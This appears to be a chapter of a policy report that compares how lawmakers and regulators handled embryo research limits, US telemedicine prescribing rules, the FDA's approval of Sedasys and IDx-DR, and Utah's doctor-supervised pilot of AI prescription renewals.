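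British law still doesn't cover embryo models. Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust, a charity, published a voluntary code in 2024. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics opposed simply classing models as embryos and warned that a similar legal interpretation had effectively halted the research in Australia. It wanted Parliament to define models as separate from embryos, ban their transfer to a uterus and set up a regulatory sandbox to test lighter oversight. In *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson likewise says that any law on models need not copy the law on embryos.

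Every human embryo in 1984 began with fertilisation, so it was sensible for Warnock's committee to count the fourteen days from that point. The committee could hardly have foreseen embryos created without fertilisation.

A medical board could have the same problem if it wrote a rule about chatbots that prescribe. The rule would not cover a pharmacy's ordering software that later took over prescribing without any conversation. A rule about who may authorise a prescription would be more likely to still apply.

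### What the limit bought and what it cost

Supporters of the limit say it made research possible by earning decades of public trust. Clark and colleagues call it historically important in fostering that trust. The British record is consistent with this, since embryo research has stayed legal under the 1990 Act and Parliament kept the limit when it revised the Act in 2008. But the Act also introduced a specialist regulator, licences and consent rules, and any of these could have reassured the public.

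The US had the same fourteen-day limit, but not in law. Its compromise was clearly less successful, because since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Abortion politics probably explains more of this than the lack of a legal limit, and the comparison is weak evidence of what the fourteen-day limit itself achieved.

A less flattering account is that the limit held back no research until 2016 and then began to block knowledge. Smajdor agrees about the earlier period. She argues that the ban had "little if any effect" on scientists' freedom because nobody could keep embryos alive for more than a few days, and that it may have been no more than a symbol of what the public would accept. But she doesn't conclude that scientists should now go further, since she considers the benefits speculative.

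The 14-day limit probably hindered very little research before 2016, but the licensing system that came with it did burden researchers. Robert Winston, an IVF pioneer, told the Lords that HFEA inspectors praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, though nothing they had praised had changed. He said that his colleague Kate Hardy, whom he considered one of the best embryologists in Europe, then gave up embryo research. This is only Winston's account, but any rule that depends on inspection imposes this kind of burden.

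The knowledge lost since 2016 is harder to measure because nobody knows what the forbidden experiments would have found. The Progress Educational Trust argues that the limit also discourages projects that approach day 14, so some of the lost knowledge may concern stages that are legal to study. In 2021 scientists still had much to learn about days 7 to 14, so the limit was probably not yet the main obstacle, but it has become a bigger one since. The Nuffield Council reported in June 2026 that laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, and no longer because the technology fails. Researchers also need real embryos from the third and fourth weeks to check whether their embryo models are accurate, and they can't safely rely on the models as a substitute until they have done so.

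The two accounts are compatible, because one mostly describes the years before 2016 and the other the years after. A limit well beyond current ability does little harm, and it can reassure people even if it stops nobody. The harm begins when the technology catches up, and by then a rule can be locked in, as a technology can. The 1990 Act gave the HFEA no power to change the limit, and ten years after the first experiments came close to it, changing it still takes an Act of Parliament, for which the government says it has no time.

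When Parliament set the 14-day limit in 1990, researchers were far from being able to keep embryos alive that long, so nobody had to give up an experiment they could otherwise have done. A ban on AI prescription renewals would be different, because Utah is already running such a system and patients who could have used it would lose that option from the first day. The embryo case therefore supports early limits mainly for capabilities that are still predicted, provided that the law also says who can change the limit and when they must review it.

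## Prescribing at a distance in the United States

The US Congress foresaw that doctors would treat patients by video, whereas Britain's Parliament could hardly have foreseen embryo models in 1990. In 2008 Congress put an exception for these doctors into a law against online drug sellers, but the exception depended on rules that a federal agency then took eighteen years to write.

### The law and its exceptions

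In September 2008 Congress passed the *Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2008*, which became law on 15 October. It concerns controlled substances, the opioids, stimulants, sedatives and other drugs that federal law sorts into five schedules by their risk of abuse. Doctors can prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V, and the tightest rules apply to Schedule II, which includes Adderall and oxycodone. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the people and businesses that prescribe or dispense controlled substances. Ryan Haight died at 18 of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller that he had bought from an online pharmacy after a doctor who had never examined him prescribed it, according to DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026).

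Several provisions show that Congress had online sellers of prescription drugs in mind. The Act makes it a crime to offer to fill a prescription based only on an online questionnaire, or to bring buyer and seller together as a go-between. An online pharmacy must name its chief pharmacist and its contracted doctors on its website.

Under the much broader central requirement, nobody may dispense a controlled drug "by means of the Internet" unless the prescriber has examined the patient in person at least once. The phrase covers any dispensing that the internet causes or facilitates, so the requirement also applies to a psychiatrist who talks to a patient by video and sends the prescription electronically.

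Requiring one in-person visit is a modest test. DEA's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025) explains that after the visit a doctor may prescribe remotely indefinitely, even if the visit took place years earlier and concerned a different complaint. Under the Act, a single examination does not prove that a prescription is legitimate. Congress used physical presence as a sign that a real doctor was treating a real patient. That sign was probably good enough to expose websites that prescribed from questionnaires, but it is little help in judging a doctor who has spent an hour with someone on a video call.

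Congress allowed seven exceptions for telemedicine, but most were no use to a patient at home. For example, one applies when the patient is in a registered hospital or clinic, and another when a second registered practitioner is in the room. The exception meant for ordinary practice let a doctor who showed a legitimate need obtain a special registration from the DEA and then prescribe without the visit. Congress ordered the government to write regulations for this registration but set no deadline.

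The Act covered the wait for regulations with a temporary definition that exempted any practitioner who consulted by two-way video from the in-person requirement. The exemption was to end three months after the regulations appeared or 15 months after the Act became law, whichever came first. No regulations appeared, so it ended in January 2010, about nine months after the in-person requirement took effect.

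### Eighteen years to write one rule

In 2018 Congress tried again with a law on the opioid crisis that gave the government one year to issue final regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Special Registration for Telemedicine*. The agency missed that deadline too, as the National Council reported in *DEA Misses Deadline for Teleprescribing Special Registration*. Patients could not use the exception in the meantime, and neither law penalized the agency for the delay.

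Another of the seven exceptions applies during a public health emergency, and Congress had exempted it from the usual procedure of publishing a proposal and taking comments. The health department declared the Covid-19 emergency on 31 January 2020, and DEA was using the exception by March. In two letters that month, it let practitioners prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V without an earlier in-person visit, by video or, for drugs that treat opioid addiction, by phone.

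As the emergency was ending in 2023, DEA proposed to make part of this waiver permanent, still without creating a special registration. It had judged such a registration "potentially burdensome" for telemedicine providers, according to the Alliance for Connected Care (2023), an advocacy group that objected to the decision. The proposals drew 38,369 comments, and many asked for changes. DEA and the health department instead extended the whole waiver, first to November 2023 and then to the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026. They published the fourth extension on 31 December 2025, the day the third ran out.

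By then DEA had changed its mind about the registration. It proposed one in January 2025, in *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2025). The final rule, which has the same title, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The DEA's final rule creates two registrations. The ordinary one covers Schedules III to V. The advanced one adds Schedule II and is open to seven specialties, which *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) lists as psychiatry, hospice, palliative care, long-term care, paediatrics, neurology and oncology. Clinicians also need a DEA registration for each state where their patients live, at $55 a state, and must check state databases of controlled prescriptions before prescribing.

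| Period | Could a doctor prescribe a controlled drug by video to a patient at home whom they had never examined in person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 to January 2010 | Yes | Temporary exemption in the 2008 Act |
| January 2010 to March 2020 | Almost never | No special registration existed |
| March 2020 to May 2023 | Yes | Emergency waiver |
| May 2023 to December 2026 | Yes | Four temporary extensions |
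| January to 15 August 2027 | Yes | Transition period in the final rule |
| After 15 August 2027 | Mostly only with a special registration or a pending application | Final rule |

Two narrower rules accompany this one, one for patients of the Department of Veterans Affairs and one for buprenorphine, an opioid that relieves withdrawal and craving and is a standard treatment for opioid addiction. According to NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards, a practitioner may prescribe an initial six-month supply of buprenorphine after a phone call if they first check the state's prescription records. DEA issued both rules in January 2025, then postponed them twice, to the end of that year.

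### What the waiver revealed about benefits and misuse

The waiver substantially changed ordinary practice. DEA's fourth extension cites an analysis of about 44.6 million controlled-drug prescriptions from 258 organisations in 2024. Prescribers issued more than 7 million of them, roughly 16%, without a prior in-person examination. The figures are unpublished and reached the agency through an interested party, so they are best treated as a rough guide to scale.

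The evidence on treating opioid addiction remotely is mostly favourable. In a 2022 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Christopher Jones and colleagues compared Medicare patients with opioid addiction from before the pandemic with a similar group from during it. The two groups totalled 175,778 people. The share who received addiction care remotely rose from 0.6% to 19.6%. Within the pandemic group, patients who received remote care had 27% higher odds of staying on medication and 33% lower odds of an overdose that needed medical treatment.

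This was an observational study, and patients who keep video appointments may be more stable to begin with. Some had also met their doctor in person before, so the results are better evidence about remote care in general than about skipping the in-person first visit. Still, an effect of this size would be unlikely if remote treatment were doing widespread damage.

The obvious danger of easier access to buprenorphine is that people will misuse or sell it. Lauren Tanz and colleagues looked for signs of this in records of overdose deaths from July 2019 to June 2021 (*JAMA Network Open*, 2023). Buprenorphine was present in 2.6% of opioid overdose deaths, and the share did not rise after the waiver began. Most of those deaths also involved other drugs. The data cover death, the most important outcome, but can't rule out misuse that stops short of it.

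The record on stimulants looks worse. In June 2024 federal agents arrested the founder and the clinical president of Done, a telehealth company that charged patients a monthly subscription. Prosecutors accused them of arranging prescriptions for more than 40 million pills of Adderall and other stimulants, often with no legitimate medical purpose. A federal jury convicted both in November 2025. The DEA treated the case as evidence that the waiver had helped such businesses emerge.

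The case shows that a company can abuse video prescribing on a very large scale. The old requirement might not have stopped the scheme, because one short in-person appointment would have satisfied the Act for every later prescription. It would have helped somewhat by making the scheme slower and more expensive, but it does not address the business model.

The rest of DEA's evidence was opinion. In a 2021 poll for the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, 67% of doctors worried that they had missed signs of drug use or addiction during the pandemic, and 75% felt that telemedicine limited their ability to judge whether patients were misusing prescription drugs. DEA acknowledged that a testing company might favour care in person. Doctors are probably right that they see less on a screen, but the poll can't show how often the missing information would have changed a prescription, or how many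 patients would have had no doctor without telemedicine.

Nobody designed the waiver to answer these questions. It let tens of thousands of clinicians prescribe at a distance without the reporting that a regulatory sandbox would have required. In September 2023, three and a half years after the waiver began, DEA was still asking the public what data would help to detect misuse. The final rule requires pharmacies to report special-registration prescriptions from 2028, but gives prescribers until 2032.

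The final rule is also an odd fit for the evidence. DEA dropped its proposal to register the online platforms that connect patients with prescribers, the provision that bore most directly on companies like Done. It also dropped a proposed requirement that doctor and patient be in the same state for Schedule II drugs, and a cap that would have kept remote prescriptions below half of a clinician's Schedule II total. The American Psychiatric Association had warned that the cap could cause "significant disruptions in patient care", according to Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth* (2026). Psychiatrists had an interest in the outcome, but so did their patients, and the cap would have treated careful and careless remote practices much the same.

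### What a default or an expiry date would have changed

The 2008 exception failed because it depended on DEA to act and left a ban in place until it did. DEA's main job in this area is to keep controlled drugs from being diverted to illegal use. The delay hurt doctors and patients but had little effect on the agency. Congress repeated its order in 2018, but that order also failed because it carried no consequence for failing to comply.

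The Act would have been better designed if Congress had let the temporary exemption run until the regulations were in force, without the 15-month limit. Video consultations would then have remained lawful even if DEA issued no regulations. Questionnaire sites would still have been illegal, because the exemption required two-way video and compliance with state medical law. If DEA feared abuse of video consultations, it would have had a reason to issue the regulations quickly.

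How much patients would have gained from a permissive default is uncertain. Few people had video appointments in 2010, and other obstacles, such as insurers' refusal to pay for them, would have remained. Only 0.6% of Medicare addiction patients received remote care before the pandemic, but that figure reflects all of these obstacles, not just the in-person requirement. A permissive default might also have let a company like Done start several years sooner, with no better monitoring than the waiver had.

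Alternatively, the 2018 law could have set a default in case DEA missed its deadline. If DEA had issued no regulations by October 2019, every practitioner with an ordinary DEA registration in the patient's state might have counted as specially registered. The pandemic waiver came only five months later, so the early benefit would have been small. But DEA would not have needed to extend the waiver four times, and clinicians would not have wondered each autumn whether they could keep their patients.

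An expiry date on the in-person requirement would have been cruder. If the requirement had lapsed, doctors could again have prescribed opioids to strangers after reading a form, subject only to the general duty to prescribe for a legitimate purpose. To prevent that, Congress would probably have renewed the whole requirement unchanged. If only its application to video had been set to expire, Congress would have had to decide about prescribing by video, which it had not meant to ban.

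The waiver had expiry dates, with mixed results. Each date made DEA act, which the 2008 Act had not done in twelve years, but the agency postponed the deadline four times. By 2025 it had good reason to, because so many patients depended on the waiver that letting it end would have done obvious and immediate harm. When Medicare's separate permission to pay for many remote visits lapsed on 30 September that year, telemedicine visits in traditional Medicare fell by 24% in 17 days, and by nearly 40% or more in several states. Congress restored the payments in November, and DEA cited the episode to justify its fourth extension.

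Expiry dates therefore put pressure on a regulator only if renewal is difficult or requires evidence. DEA and the health department could extend the waiver by themselves, and nobody required them to publish what they had learned in the previous year.

The new rule repeats part of the original design. Clinicians must apply for a special registration by 15 August 2027 to keep prescribing after the transition, and DEA expects to open applications by 15 June. DEA (2026) described the rule as a permanent path that would end reliance on temporary extensions. But if the application system opens more than two months late, nobody will be able to apply in time, and patients will again depend on the agency to grant an extension.

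A medical board would run the same risk if it banned AI from renewing prescriptions "except as the board may later authorise". It could avoid this by setting a deadline for its decision and stating what happens if it misses the deadline, for instance that a supervised trial with error reporting may go ahead.

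## Automated sedation and autonomous eye screening

For years, doctors who wanted to prescribe by video could not apply for the exception Congress had promised them. The maker of a medical device, by contrast, can always submit evidence to the FDA, which approves the device, refuses it or asks for more evidence.

Two devices that went through this process took over a clinician's task. Sedasys sedated patients during colonoscopies without an anaesthetist at the bedside, and its maker withdrew it in 2016, three years after approval. IDx-DR checks eye photographs for diabetic disease and gives a result without a specialist. The FDA authorised it in 2018, but few patients have had the test.

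### Sedasys

Propofol sedates patients quickly and wears off quickly, but too much can stop their breathing. Its US label therefore limits its administration to people trained in general anaesthesia. A clinic doing colonoscopies could pay such a person to give propofol, or have a nurse give slower sedatives under the gastroenterologist's direction.

Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, built Sedasys so that the gastroenterologist and nurse could use propofol themselves. The machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and checked that patients could still respond by prompting them to squeeze a handset. If oxygen or breathing fell too far, the machine reduced or stopped the drug.

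Ethicon tested Sedasys on 1,000 patients at eight sites in 2007, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013). Half the patients, chosen at random, had Sedasys, and the rest had the usual sedation from a nurse. Neither group had an anaesthetist.

| Outcome | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy patients whose oxygen fell below 90% for more than 15 seconds | 5% | 15% |
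| Average oxygen shortfall in colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Average oxygen shortfall in upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Patients sedated more deeply than intended | 2.4% | 1.0% |

The shortfall, the trial's main measure, combines how far oxygen fell with how long it stayed low. Sedasys did clearly better in colonoscopy, but the difference in upper endoscopy could easily have been chance.

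Deep sedation affected 12 Sedasys patients and 5 of the others. With so few cases, this difference could be chance, but deep sedation was the danger the propofol label was meant to prevent.

In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 to approve the device with conditions, but the agency refused. Johnson & Johnson told analysts in 2010 that it had appealed the refusal, according to *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*, published by AORN, an association of operating-room nurses. The FDA's refusal letter was dated the previous October, according to FDAnews' *J&J’s Persistence With Sedasys Pays Off With Approvable Letter* (2012).

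The FDA thought the cases of deep sedation were a reason not to let more kinds of staff give propofol. Ethicon had proposed extra training, but no study had shown that it prepared staff to rescue a patient.

The agency also asked for data with anaesthetists in the comparison group, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC Review. Johnson & Johnson replied that the FDA had never mentioned this. If so, the omission is surprising, because the two sides had met six times before Ethicon submitted its trial plan. The trial compared Sedasys with a nurse giving other drugs, so it couldn't show whether the machine was as safe as an anaesthetist giving propofol.

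The American Society of Anesthesiologists had raised concerns at the panel meeting and supported the refusal. It told the FDA that the safety data were thin, that the machine was limited in how it measured oxygen and carbon dioxide, and that the machine could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness (Becker's Hospital Review, *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*).

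The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013, five years after Ethicon applied and three years after Europe and Canada had approved it. The approval required a team member, with training developed by an independent body, whose only task was to manage the sedation. An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site and immediately available, so clinics could not do without one, though one professional could perhaps have covered several rooms.

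The FDA made lifting this last condition depend on two studies. In the first, of 866 patients, a single confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm would keep the condition in place. The second would enrol 7,430 patients and had to show with 99% confidence that anaesthesia professionals needed to rescue no more than one patient in 1,000. It would fail if there were two rescues, or one caused by poor training.

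This was a strict test, because even if the true rate were one rescue in 5,000, two or more rescues would occur by chance in about 44% of studies of that size.

The trigger also depended on sales, because Ethicon needed thousands of patients to get the condition lifted. But the condition gave clinics less reason to buy the machine. The alarm study ended with 51 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

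At approval, Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* put the potential US market at 15 million procedures. AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reported that only a handful of facilities were using Sedasys when Ethicon withdrew it. Ethicon said it wanted to invest in other products and denied that safety was a factor, while AORN thought poor sales were part of the reason. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists a May 2015 recall in the FDA's most serious class, so there had been at least one safety problem.

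Opposition from anaesthetists may have contributed to the poor sales. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* describes "tremendous pushback" from them over patient safety. But the effect of their opposition is hard to separate from that of the FDA's condition, which would probably have put off many clinics anyway.

### IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, causes more than 24,000 people in the US to lose some of their sight each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

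The company IDx designed its test for the family doctor's office. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software reports whether it found more than mild disease. If it did, the patient should see a specialist.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs for the AI system after four hours of training. For comparison, expert photographers took more detailed images, which a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded. Complete results were available for 819 patients.

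| | Specialist centre found more than mild disease | Specialist centre did not |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR found it | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR did not | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the test detected the disease in 87.2% of patients who had it (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of patients who did not (its specificity). The targets, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA in advance, were 85% and 82.5%.

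Abràmoff founded the company, and the test beat its sensitivity target only narrowly. The specialist centre had no complete grading for another 40 patients, and if the test had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. It is very unlikely to have been wrong about all of them, and its measured sensitivity of 87% is higher than that of ophthalmologists in earlier studies, who examined the eye directly and caught between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard.

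An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, so a profession that relied on that figure would have expected about 3 missed cases in every 100. The system used in the clinics missed about 13. The researchers attribute the drop in sensitivity partly to a more demanding comparison and partly to less experienced photographers.

The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. A patient harmed by a wrong result can therefore claim against the company, which partly makes up for the missing licensee, but a medical board still has no one to discipline.

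Since January 2021, US clinics have had a billing code for AI analysis of retinal photographs. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports a search for that code in the records of almost 5 million patients with diabetes. Only 3,440 of them, about 0.07%, had had the test. The rate was 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023, while the use of older forms of remote eye imaging almost tripled. The count includes all brands of AI test, so it overstates the use of IDx-DR in these records, but it misses tests that clinics did not bill.

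Use also appears low in insurance claims. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found 14,133 uses of AI software of any kind among 16 million commercially insured adults between 2018 and 2023. A single heart-scan analysis accounted for 10,575 of them, leaving at most 3,558 for the eye test.

Medicare use is higher. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* counted 157,956 claims for AI-enabled care in 2023 and ranked the eye test among the five most used services, though heart services dominated.

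These counts all stop at 2023, and use may have risen since. In December 2025, Eyes On Eyecare (2025) still called uptake minimal, but based this on the same 3,440 patients. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but that number doesn't measure how often they use it.

The reasons for low use seem fairly ordinary. Hutton lists cost, lack of awareness and the difficulty of fitting the test into a clinic's routine. Medicare's national payment was $45.75 a test, and a small practice has to cover a camera and staff time from that.

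Patients may be worse off as a result. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) describes a study of 3,745 patients with diabetes, of whom 393 came through AI screening and the rest through a doctor's referral. Those screened by AI were more likely to see an eye specialist, particularly if they were African American, according to The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access*. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, but those who agreed to a photograph may also have been more willing to see a specialist.

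### What prior approval can and cannot establish

Prior approval can establish how well a fixed product does a fixed task in a defined group of patients. IDx locked its software before the trial, so the results apply to one version. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a new study at eight primary care sites, which the manufacturer ran when it later paired the test with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye. Approval can therefore cover an updated product if the regulator requires new evidence.

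It deals less well with changes in how people use the same product. The IDx-DR trial recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, which raised the share with eye disease to about 24%. The test flagged 238 patients, of whom 65 (27%) did not have the disease. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have it, a test with the same accuracy would correctly refer 87 of every 1,000 patients and mistakenly refer 84.

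Patients might also treat a clear result as a full eye examination, although the test looks for only one disease. In the trial it did not flag six patients with a possible sign of glaucoma, and the researchers estimated that about two of the six had glaucoma. This matters little if patients still see an eye doctor, but a clear result could do harm if it persuades them not to go.

Use of Sedasys could also have drifted. In the trial, staff gave at least one extra dose in 77% of colonoscopies, and the machine allowed extra doses even when a patient was short of oxygen or unresponsive. Staff in a hurry might have given them more freely than staff in a trial.

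Approval also does not show whether anyone will want the product. The FDA asks whether a device is safe and effective, but a clinic also has to ask whether it saves money and fits the working day. People who predicted large sales for Sedasys ignored the clinic's question, as did some who forecast that AI would soon replace radiologists. A profession therefore need not assume that an approved machine will soon be widely used.

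### When practitioners judge their replacements

Anaesthetists could lobby against Sedasys, but the FDA made the decision. State licensing boards are more exposed to self-interest, because practitioners often hold most of the seats and may be judging a product that would replace them.

The leading US case concerns teeth whitening. Dentists in North Carolina offered it, and then other businesses began to sell it for less. Dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and the businesses withdrew.

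The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, took action against the board, and the Supreme Court ruled for the FTC by six votes to three in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). States are largely immune from federal competition law, but a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates shares that immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto them and have no stake in the market. The dissenting justices thought the board was immune because the state had created it and given it its powers.

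The ruling still allows practitioners to sit on boards and does not settle whether the dentists were wrong about safety. Under it, an unsupervised medical board risks liability under competition law if it orders an AI company to stop practising medicine. A board that only advises the state, as Utah's does, faces much less risk because an official makes the decision. Competition law generally does not cover lobbying, so the ruling would not have stopped the anaesthetists' campaign.

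The main reply is that practitioners know the risks best. Anaesthetists have to rescue patients who receive too much propofol, so they reasonably worried about loss of consciousness. The trial recorded some cases of it, and the FDA, which had no fees to lose, reached a similar view. The North Carolina dentists' case was weaker because most of their complaints were about price. A board can check any warning from practitioners by asking whether the data support it and whether someone without a stake agrees.

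Practitioners know less about the people they never see. An eye specialist can rightly say that IDx-DR is no substitute for a full examination, but many patients with diabetes don't get one, so their alternative to the AI test may be no test at all. Boards need evidence about these patients from other sources, preferably not only the manufacturer, which has an interest in the answer.

A profession's silence doesn't prove that a machine is safe either. Sedasys threatened anaesthetists' work, whereas IDx-DR sends patients to eye specialists. In the records that Hutton describes, 7.74% of AI eye tests led to a detailed retinal scan, compared with 5.53% of traditional remote tests. Eye specialists therefore had less financial reason to look for faults in IDx-DR than anaesthetists had to look for them in Sedasys.

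## AI renewal of prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic started with real patients in Utah, and the state is gathering evidence as they use the system, whereas IDx had to prove in a trial that its eye test was accurate before clinics could buy it. A doctor checks every renewal at first, and the state can loosen that check if the results are good. This resembles the small pilot in the two-period example, except that the results may not be enough to determine whether the tool is harmful.

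### A waiver for one company

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 through SB 149. The office can suspend specific state rules while a company in any industry tests an AI product, so that the state can collect data and report to legislators. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the office's director, Zach Boyd, said these suspensions suit products with no "good regulatory pathway", either because state law is unclear or because it forbids them.

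The office calls the resulting contract a regulatory mitigation agreement, which is Utah's form of regulatory sandbox. It had signed two before Doctronic's, according to the National Law Review. One was with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and the other was with Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions.

The state announced the October 2025 agreement on 6 January 2026, so many accounts date it to January. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track safety, cost and whether patients kept taking their medicine, and to publish the findings.

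Utah can waive its own rules but not the federal limits on prescribing. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA, which spent years examining Sedasys, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah. The FDA could change that position without the state's consent.

### What the system may renew

A patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the old prescription label or the bottle. The system then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

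Patients answer questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in their health, and the AI system compares the answers with clinical guidelines. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and the pharmacist can see that the order came from an AI.

The system must pass a case to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or is too complex. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but does not specify them. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. Patients must see a clinician, in person or remotely, after a limited number of renewals.

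The agreement listed 192 eligible drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list also includes melatonin, vitamin E and ibuprofen, so the number somewhat overstates how much prescribing the system could take over. The system may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and, supposedly, anything that needs routine laboratory monitoring. Clinical experts licensed in Utah reviewed the list before launch and had several riskier drugs removed.

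### Three phases and no pass mark

The agreement relaxes the doctors' checks in stages.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share approved by the AI, agreement with doctors, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
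| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them.

The agreement sets no pass marks, such as how often doctors must agree with the system before they stop approving renewals in advance. In its April 2026 reply to the medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" in the first phase, and that the third phase can begin only if the system is "deemed safe" in the first two. The office can change or cancel the pilot, so in practice it decides when each phase ends. It consults the state's licensing division, while the medical board sees the results but has no vote.

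The FDA took almost the opposite approach with Sedasys, setting an exact test that was very hard to pass. Utah's test is easier to adapt to surprises, but outsiders can't check whether the company has passed it.

The first two phases also cover only 1,250 patients, too few to reliably reveal rare but serious harms. If AI renewals seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 29% chance that none of these patients came to serious harm. The third phase could then begin before any serious harm had been recorded.

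### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from the first phase. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and TechTarget reported that it passed the other 28% to a doctor.

Doctors' agreement with the recommended renewals is reported as both 91% and 97%. The 91% figure is the share that the first doctor accepted. In the remaining cases, that doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the request. The 97% figure is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of the two doctors found appropriate.

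The table shows what these percentages would mean for 1,000 requests, assuming that doctors assessed every case the system passed on.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, doctor thought this right | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

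The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because second doctors reviewed only the renewals that the first doctors had doubted. They might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first doctors had accepted. The 91% figure is fairer, although some first doctors may have been stricter than necessary. In its presentation *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah told the medical board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

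A more basic limitation of agreement is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about something important, or the patient forgot to mention it, both doctors could approve a bad renewal.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small without giving its size. The first phase covers 250 patients, so the results probably come from a few hundred requests at most. If there were 250 requests, the system would have recommended about 180 renewals, including about five that neither doctor would have accepted. With a sample that small, the true rate of such renewals could plausibly be between 1% and 6%.

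Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which doctors found it too cautious. That would spare some patients a delay, but doctors would then have tested a stricter system than the one in use. IDx avoided this problem by locking its software. Regular updates are expected under Utah's agreement, which has no provision for repeating the first phase after an update.

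The 91% agreement rate is Doctronic's own measurement. Its doctors reviewed the renewals, and although they questioned 9% of them, they work for a company that benefits when they agree with its system. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, pointed out early on that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. The office has since started one, which will also check the data Doctronic reported, but its results are not out yet.

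The state has limited evidence on safety. About three months after launch, the office wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But a doctor had approved every renewal, so the record reflects the AI and the doctor together. When its doctors disagreed with the system, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team tried to misuse the system and found possible weaknesses, which the office thought were unlikely to harm typical users.

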